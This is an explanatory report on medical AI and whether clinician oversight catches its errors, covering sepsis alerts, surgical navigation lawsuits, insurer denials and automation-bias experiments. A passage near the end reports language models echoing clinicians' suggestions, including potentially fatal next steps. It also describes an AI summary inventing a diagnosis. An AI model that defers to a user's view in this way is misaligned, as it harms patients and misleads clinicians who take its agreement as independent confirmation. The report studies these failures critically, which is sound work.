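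Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in June 2022, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A court order keeps those records from the public, and Reuters could not verify the claims in either suit.

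The same surgeon operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. She alleges in her suit that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. She also alleges that the surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether he had. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system.

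If the plaintiffs are right about the display, the surgeon's authority did little to protect them. He chose each movement and could have stopped at any moment, but he had no reason to stop if he believed the instrument was safely inside the sinus. Every later choice depended on the software's interpretation of the facts. And if he did give the warning, he could advise the company about the update but could not decide when it reached the operating room.

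### The Epic Sepsis Model: many alerts, few of them right

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic record system many US hospitals use, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis as a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses which score triggers an alert and how staff must respond.

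Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, including 2,552 in which sepsis occurred. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). In 660 of the 843 cases it caught, the patient received timely antibiotics, so it identified only 183 patients whose treatment was late.

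The Epic model also ranked patients poorly. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, who led the evaluation, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on a different definition.

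That choice of timing matters because a score can rise in response to what doctors do. Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* describes a 2024 study in which the model's accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. An alert based on such inputs partly repeats what a doctor already thinks, but a nurse could easily mistake it for independent evidence.

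In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the real alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version did better at every site and on every measure, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used.

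| Hospitals and period | Version | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 2 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 82% | 11% |

Only the two middle rows can be compared directly, because the other studies used different alert settings and sometimes a different definition of sepsis. These two rows show that the share of correct alerts roughly doubled, but 74% to 87% of the patients the new version flagged did not have sepsis.

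The figures per patient also make the model look somewhat better than it is in practice, since staff respond to alerts as they arrive and the model produces a new score four times an hour. Wong and colleagues calculated that a hospital would have to assess or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, most studies of such models do not validate them comprehensively, and many evaluate results per patient.

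Some patients become septic before the model can help. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. An alert that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases.

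Hospitals cannot safely copy each other's alert thresholds either. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version also performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs local data to do it well. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

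None of these accuracy studies measured whether patients lived longer, and an inaccurate alert may still help if it speeds up treatment. Epic responded to the 2024 study by citing hospitals that had reported better patient outcomes with the same model. Trials of other alert procedures make such benefits plausible. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag in the record also sent an automatic notice to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. The trial tested the flag and the notice together, so the pharmacist's involvement may account for much of the gain.

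### Nurses who doubted the alert

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when a sepsis alert appeared. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and objected that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives Hart's account. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

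The alert only indicated a risk. The hospital's protocol required an order for fluids in response, and the charge nurse enforced that order. Hart could refuse to carry it out, but he could not choose a different treatment. The patient got a different treatment because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, followed a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong. She believed the software had not allowed for her patient's leukaemia. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's summary of a 2023 Wall Street Journal article, she said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and that she risked discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, at some risk of infection, and the test was negative.

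UC Davis disputes her account of the rules. It says the protocol is a recommendation, nurses should use their clinical judgement and contact the physician, and overrides lead to discipline only if they are blatantly against standards of care. Both accounts may be sincere, because a nurse who expects punishment will follow a recommendation as if it were an order. The hospital's written policy therefore does not establish who held the authority on that shift.

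Neither article identifies who made the alert, so the two cases are not evidence against Epic's model in particular. They are also weak evidence of how often this happens. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of that group, 17% could override the software, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The 31% is fewer than 80 people, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer a union's survey.

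Nurses also miss sepsis, so requiring someone to check every flagged patient protects those whose illness is not obvious. But a mandatory response should depend on how often the alert is right and how much harm the response can do. In the 2021 test, 12% of alerts were correct, so a nurse who dismissed them all would be right about seven times in eight but would miss the one patient in eight who had sepsis. Checking eight patients to find that one is a reasonable use of a nurse's time. Giving all eight a large volume of fluid is much harder to defend, because the treatment is dangerous for someone on dialysis.

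Even a rule that only requires staff to assess each alert takes time from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every one, which pulls them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with the care teams.

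Alerts can leave more room for the nurse's own judgement. Columbia University's Concern model uses nurses' behaviour, such as how often they check on a patient and whether they write "seems off" in the notes. When it rates a patient as at risk, it prompts the nurse to work out what is happening. Early results suggest that it warns of deterioration 5 to 26 hours sooner than traditional methods. Like the first Epic model, it draws on clinicians' suspicions, but it does so openly, so the nurse can interpret the score with that in mind.

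Newer nurses, however, often trust the algorithm over their own observations, according to Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan. This is an example of automation bias, and punishing overrides would presumably make it worse.

### How a sentence in the record becomes a fact

In 2025, an AI-written summary of a London patient's medical record included a false diagnosis of diabetes. The patient was then invited to diabetic screening. The known consequence was small, but a similar error could lead to a wrong prescription.

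A language model that summarises a patient's record can add a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the source. A busy member of staff then saves the draft, or the software files it automatically. Once in the record, the false diagnosis usually looks the same as one that a doctor made after a blood test. A doctor with ten minutes for the next appointment has no reason to doubt it, because the record is where people check facts. If the false diagnosis is diabetes, a program that sends letters to everyone with the condition will include this patient. The letter then goes into the record and seems to confirm the diagnosis.

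The screening service has formal authority over a screening invitation, but in a case like this the invitation depends on the summary. Whoever could have corrected the summary was the last person who could, in practice, have stopped the invitation, and may not have realised that saving a document would start a clinical action.

Errors can spread to other software by the same route. The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses recorded diagnoses as inputs, along with laboratory values, vital signs and nurses' assessments (Dutta et al.). A false diagnosis generated by one model could therefore change another model's risk score, and the nurse who receives the alert would see only the score.

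If a summary includes an invented diagnosis, the patient may receive a letter about it and ring the clinic to question it. No such letter goes out when a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, so the omission may stay hidden until a doctor prescribes the drug.

Careful checking is the obvious protection against errors in AI-drafted notes, but it takes up time the software is meant to save. Tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note have spread quickly because clinicians want to spend less time on paperwork. Scientific American reports that studies found savings of between almost nothing and 22 minutes a day. For a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, even 22 minutes is only about a minute per note, which the doctor could easily use up comparing the draft with what the patient said. A hospital that counts on saving time therefore needs doctors to check the notes fairly quickly.

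The same technology is easier to supervise when it leads the reader back to an original document. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records. One physician there reported that it found critical information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team with six pathologists reach a definitive diagnosis. The specialists could judge that information for themselves. A record system could let readers of AI-written summaries do the same by linking each diagnosis to the test or letter behind it, and by keeping unlinked diagnoses out of automatic searches until a clinician confirms them.

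### nH Predict: an estimate and a target

Medicare Advantage plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public programme for older people, through private insurers. The plans decide how long to pay for post-acute care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need such care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the insurance industry, reports that the program compares the patient with about six million others in a database and gives an estimate in days.

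The best-known lawsuit over the program is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), his estate and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements.

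UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*), and the plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise. A spokesperson for Optum, another part of UnitedHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool, nH Predict, does not make coverage determinations. Becker's repeats the statement in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Staff clearly do use the tool, since UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) has a section on how its care coordinators work with it.

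Optum's statement could be true even if most of the practical authority rested with the software. A medical director may sign every denial, but the outcome depends on how freely the staff who prepare the case can depart from the estimate. Potter, relying on reporting by the news outlet STAT, writes that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day projection, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for clinical judgement. If it applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could grant one person an extra week but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate.

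### The 90% figure

The "90% error rate" that many headlines give nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At the alleged rates, if 100,000 patients received a denial, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 denials, so the share of wrong denials could in principle be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%.

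People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But many frail patients with equally strong cases may lack the strength or help to appeal. A reversal also does not prove that the program's estimate was wrong, because the second reviewer may have had new documents or disagreed with a human decision.

High reversal rates are common in Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that the plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and the plans or outside reviewers overturned more than 80% of those appealed. These figures cover all insurers, whether or not they use an algorithm, so a 90% reversal rate does not by itself show that nH Predict performed unusually badly. The appeal rates of 12% and 0.2% differ widely,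 so the two sources may cover different kinds of denial.

### Where the lawsuit stands

The estate filed the case in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed some claims and let others proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. At that stage a US judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not confirm them. In September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to examine the named plaintiffs' cases first and postpone the wider exchange of evidence.

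The March 2026 order may be the most important so far. According to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth must produce its documents analysing or discussing nH Predict, records about its internal AI review board, and the names of the care coordinators and medical directors involved in denials for 300 patients. It must also produce performance evaluations and pay records for those two groups of staff. The evaluations and pay records could show whether employees were penalised for disagreeing with nH Predict's estimate, which an approval log would not show.

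In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for class certification, the step that would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Notice of Hearing on Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) said the company wanted to change its formal answer to the complaint. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposes the change as too late. The amendment would add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. This defence targets the plaintiffs' argument that members overpaid for insurance that did not deliver what it promised. None of these documents decides whether nH Predict replaced clinicians' judgement.

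Other insurers face similar lawsuits. Humana, which also used nH Predict, is defending a class action. A suit against Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is accurate, the doctors had formal authority over every denial but no time to review the claims.

### Reports, recalls and missing trials

The FDA lists 1,357 products that use AI. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports about devices on that list in the agency's records between 2021 and October 2025, according to Tuoi Tre News. At least 115 of the reports mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may involve either bad predictions or faults unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable. The count also has the same weaknesses as the TruDi reports.

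Much can depend on who investigates a reported failure. According to 16 reports, Medtronic's implantable heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that its device had missed only one event, and said that no patient came to harm. It attributed some of the other incidents to "user confusion" or to the display of data, and declined to explain each one fully. Even if Medtronic is right, these explanations do not clear the product as a whole, because a patient whose doctor overlooks a rhythm due to the display is no better off than if the algorithm had missed it.

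Recalls are firmer evidence than reports, because they mean a manufacturer or the regulator found a fault that needed correcting. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them less than a year after authorisation. That is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A recall does not mean a patient was injured, and the correction may be a software update. But faults found so early suggest that testing before release was inadequate.

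FDA rules do not require most AI devices to be tested on patients before sale. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that manufacturers can instead cite an earlier authorised device, even one without AI. The agency also lost people who could scrutinise devices more closely when about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its key units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The US health department says it applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

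Trials after authorisation rarely supply the missing evidence. Lunde (2026) reviewed the same 1,357 devices and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search may have missed studies that did not name the product, and software that only sharpens an image may not need a trial that measures survival. But accuracy on test images is not enough for a device that shows a surgeon where an instrument is, because whether the patient is injured depends on what the surgeon does with the information.

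## Does clinician review catch the machine's errors?

Hospitals and manufacturers usually rely on a clinician to stop a wrong output before it reaches the patient. Researchers have tested this safeguard by giving clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice and counting how often they followed it.

### What a clinician can add

Clinicians know things that never reach the software. A nurse can see that a patient looks grey, or hear from his daughter that he stopped taking his tablets last week. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert because he saw the patient's catheter. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, explains that regulators and hospitals can help keep medical AI safe, but much of the work falls to the provider in the room, who presumably knows the patient and the setting.

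Clinicians can also collect new evidence. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinic in Nairobi where an AI tool was checking the work of a clinical officer named Njeri. She listened to an infant's chest with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, which can be a sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day, but the software could not have detected the sound without her examination.

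There is also a statistical argument for review. Suppose a clinician and an AI system each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of cancers, so even a reviewer no better than the software will catch most of the cancers it misses. But this works only if the reviewer judges the case independently, because a reviewer who starts from the software's answer will tend to repeat its mistakes.

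### The BMJ critique

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that this policy rests on a "fragile assumption". The policy requires clinicians to reliably correct complex systems whose workings they cannot see, while also caring for patients, which already takes all their time and attention.

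In one example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. She may also be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

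This endocrinologist is in a better position than most reviewers, because she has seen the nodule herself and knows how to interpret it. She has noticed the disagreement, but she may give in because overriding the tool is harder for her than agreeing with it. A doctor who reads only an AI summary may never notice a disagreement.

In a Lancet viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) go further and call human oversight more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. They argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce it to cursory approval. Both articles are arguments, and experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers miss errors.

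### Physicians who received wrong advice

The problem is older than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

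In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

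| | Correct advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the advice in the second group was correct. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Physicians also chose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

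The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Some of the gap may be the benefit the first group got from correct advice. Because every participant had taken the training, the trial also cannot rule out that it helped somewhat, though it did not solve the problem.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which 259 clinicians in nine US states decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI predictions made the clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI. They gave more unnecessary treatments and left more patients without treatment they needed.

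Explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch an AI's errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect. This is a problem for any policy that treats an explanation as enough for independent review, because a clinician can read a plausible explanation of a wrong answer and still miss the mistake.

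### Drafts that physicians send unread

A physician can send an AI-drafted reply to a patient with one click, whereas diagnosing a written case at least requires thinking about the diagnosis. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. It also reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, though 75% considered the drafts safe.

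The study was a small simulation, and physicians may be more careful or more hurried with their own patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated annotations. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

Researchers at Dartmouth College compared AI-generated replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

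Time pressure is a plausible cause of missed errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes that earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that its effect may depend on the task. How hard an output is to verify may also matter.

### When the software gets worse and nobody notices

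A system that has worked well for months can fail after an update or a fault in its inputs. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. With help from an AI, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

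Participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants overrode 58% of its errors. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have overridden about 50%, since there were only two possible answers. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture in that block as an extra clue. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

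Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, a step many designers advise because they expect people to defend a view they have already reached. These participants did worse in the last block, scoring 52% compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The accuracy of their unaided answers stayed about the same throughout, so they often had the right answer and then gave it up. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they lost confidence in themselves faster than in the AI.

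A real fault would probably be less extreme and less sudden than this one, and a doctor with a patient in the room would have more information than a recording provides. But the result weakens the case for relying on an initial judgement alone for protection.

### Warnings and second opinions

Telling physicians which recommendations to check seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 physicians trained in AI were given six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

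The average rating of three other language models set the light's colour, so software did part of the reviewing. This helps when the other models detect the error, but if all three share it, the light will be green and the physician will have even less reason to check.

Physicians can also undermine an AI second opinion by giving their own view first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first received the case alone, then the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to still do its own analysis.

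On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it, partly by copying it, and 5.4 points less often when the list left it out. That drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggested next steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for that version of Gemini.

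A physician who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may therefore get her own opinion back, better worded, and mistake it for independent confirmation. She can avoid this by recording her view where the model has no access to it. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy that the three models they tested had lost to misleading input.

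### Checks that leave the clinician to decide

In most of these experiments, the AI's advice is wrong far more often than any useful product's would be. The experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice, but not whether a clinician with AI does better than a clinician alone, which is usually the case. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from many fields, and people with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of them, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. But on average, the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

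Diagnosis seems to follow the same pattern. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Such trials usually give the physicians and the AI the same written facts, which removes the clinician's main advantage, the ability to examine the patient, so they are weak evidence that the physician adds nothing.

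Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, reversed the usual roles by having an AI tool check the clinician's work. The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician examines the patient and fills in the record. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes and raises a red alert if it classifies something in them as incorrect or harmful. The clinician can change the plan or carry on. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult.

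In a study of about 40,000 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. At Penda's volume, this would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. The gains depended on fitting the tool into the clinic's routine and actively encouraging clinicians to use it. The study, in which OpenAI was a partner, did not establish whether patients recovered better.

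In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
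| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a modest benefit is possible and a large one is unlikely. Reviewers who read 2,000 of the records judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often in the AI group, with about 1.7 times the odds for each. They judged what clinicians had written down, so some of this difference may reflect better notes rather than better care.

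The red alerts help explain why better plans did not clearly lead to better outcomes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. Since nearly all the advice was good, most of the unjustified decisions were presumably failures to follow it, which is the opposite of automation bias. Clinicians could disregard good advice because they were free to refuse any alert, and that freedom also protects patients when an alert is wrong.

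The trial has other limits. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement. Deaths and hospital admissions were rare enough that detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients, so the trial cannot rule out rare harms. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models.

A more targeted warning may have saved lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which software analysed heart tracings and warned the responsible physician when it rated a patient at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The reduction was mainly among patients the software had rated high risk. These patients were much sicker than Penda's, so each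 useful warning could make a bigger difference.

Both tools add a check to care that a clinician is already giving. If an alert fails to appear, the patient gets roughly the care they would have had without the software, unless the clinician has come to depend on it. If an alert is wrong, the clinician can examine the patient again, whereas participants in the heart-sound experiment could only replay the same recording.

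### Why a better model may need a better reviewer

If the software produces *N* outputs, a fraction *e* of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of those errors, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors reach patients.

Suppose a clinic's software produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of these 200 errors, they miss 60. The vendor then releases a model that is wrong only 0.5% of the time. Reviewers now see an error in every 200 outputs instead of every 50, so they become less watchful and catch only 40%. Over another 10,000 outputs, they miss 30 of the 50 errors. The model's error rate has fallen by three quarters, but the number of missed errors has fallen only by half.

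| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors | Caught | Reach patients | Outputs read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 | 71 |
| 1% | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 250 |
| 0.5% | 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 286 |

If the new model were only twice as good, the drop in attention would cancel the whole improvement. Because it is four times as good, patients are better off even if the reviewers stop checking altogether, since 50 errors is still fewer than 60. The calculation therefore doesn't justify keeping a worse model, but it does show that a hospital cannot assume its reviewers will be as effective after an upgrade as before.

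Reviewers can also introduce errors. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time but the people using it were right only 81% of the time, so they must have rejected some correct answers. If the clinic's reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, they add about 100 errors with either model. With the old model, they still prevent more errors than they cause. With the new one, they catch 20 and add about 100, so the clinic would have fewer errors without that review step. Review could still be worthwhile because some errors are more serious than others, and preventing one fatal dose may outweigh adding many small mistakes.

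The figures of 70% and 40% are illustrative. Physicians caught fewer than 70% of the errors in the mammogram, message and heart-sound experiments, but no trial has shown how far catch rates fall as clinical software improves. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that few studies mentioned the loss of skill or alertness and that none had evaluated it systematically over time. The expectation that catch rates will fall comes largely from aviation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes how automation eroded pilots' skills and awareness, which made them more dependent on it. Pilots called colleagues who could no longer fly confidently by hand "children of the magenta line", after the computer-generated course on their displays.

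### What a reviewer needs

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for effective oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them: reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. The experiments suggest that reviewers also need information that does not come from the system under review, and feedback on the errors they miss.

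Reviewers' time is the easiest thing to check. At one minute each, 10,000 outputs take 167 hours to review. If the rota does not include those hours, reviewers will have to skip some outputs, and the clinic should decide openly which ones they will read.

To check whether an AI summary is true, a reviewer needs independent information, meaning the patient, the original scan or the patient's own words. A reviewer who sees only the summary can check only whether it is coherent. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the software show no recommendation when the model has seen too few similar cases to have a basis for one.

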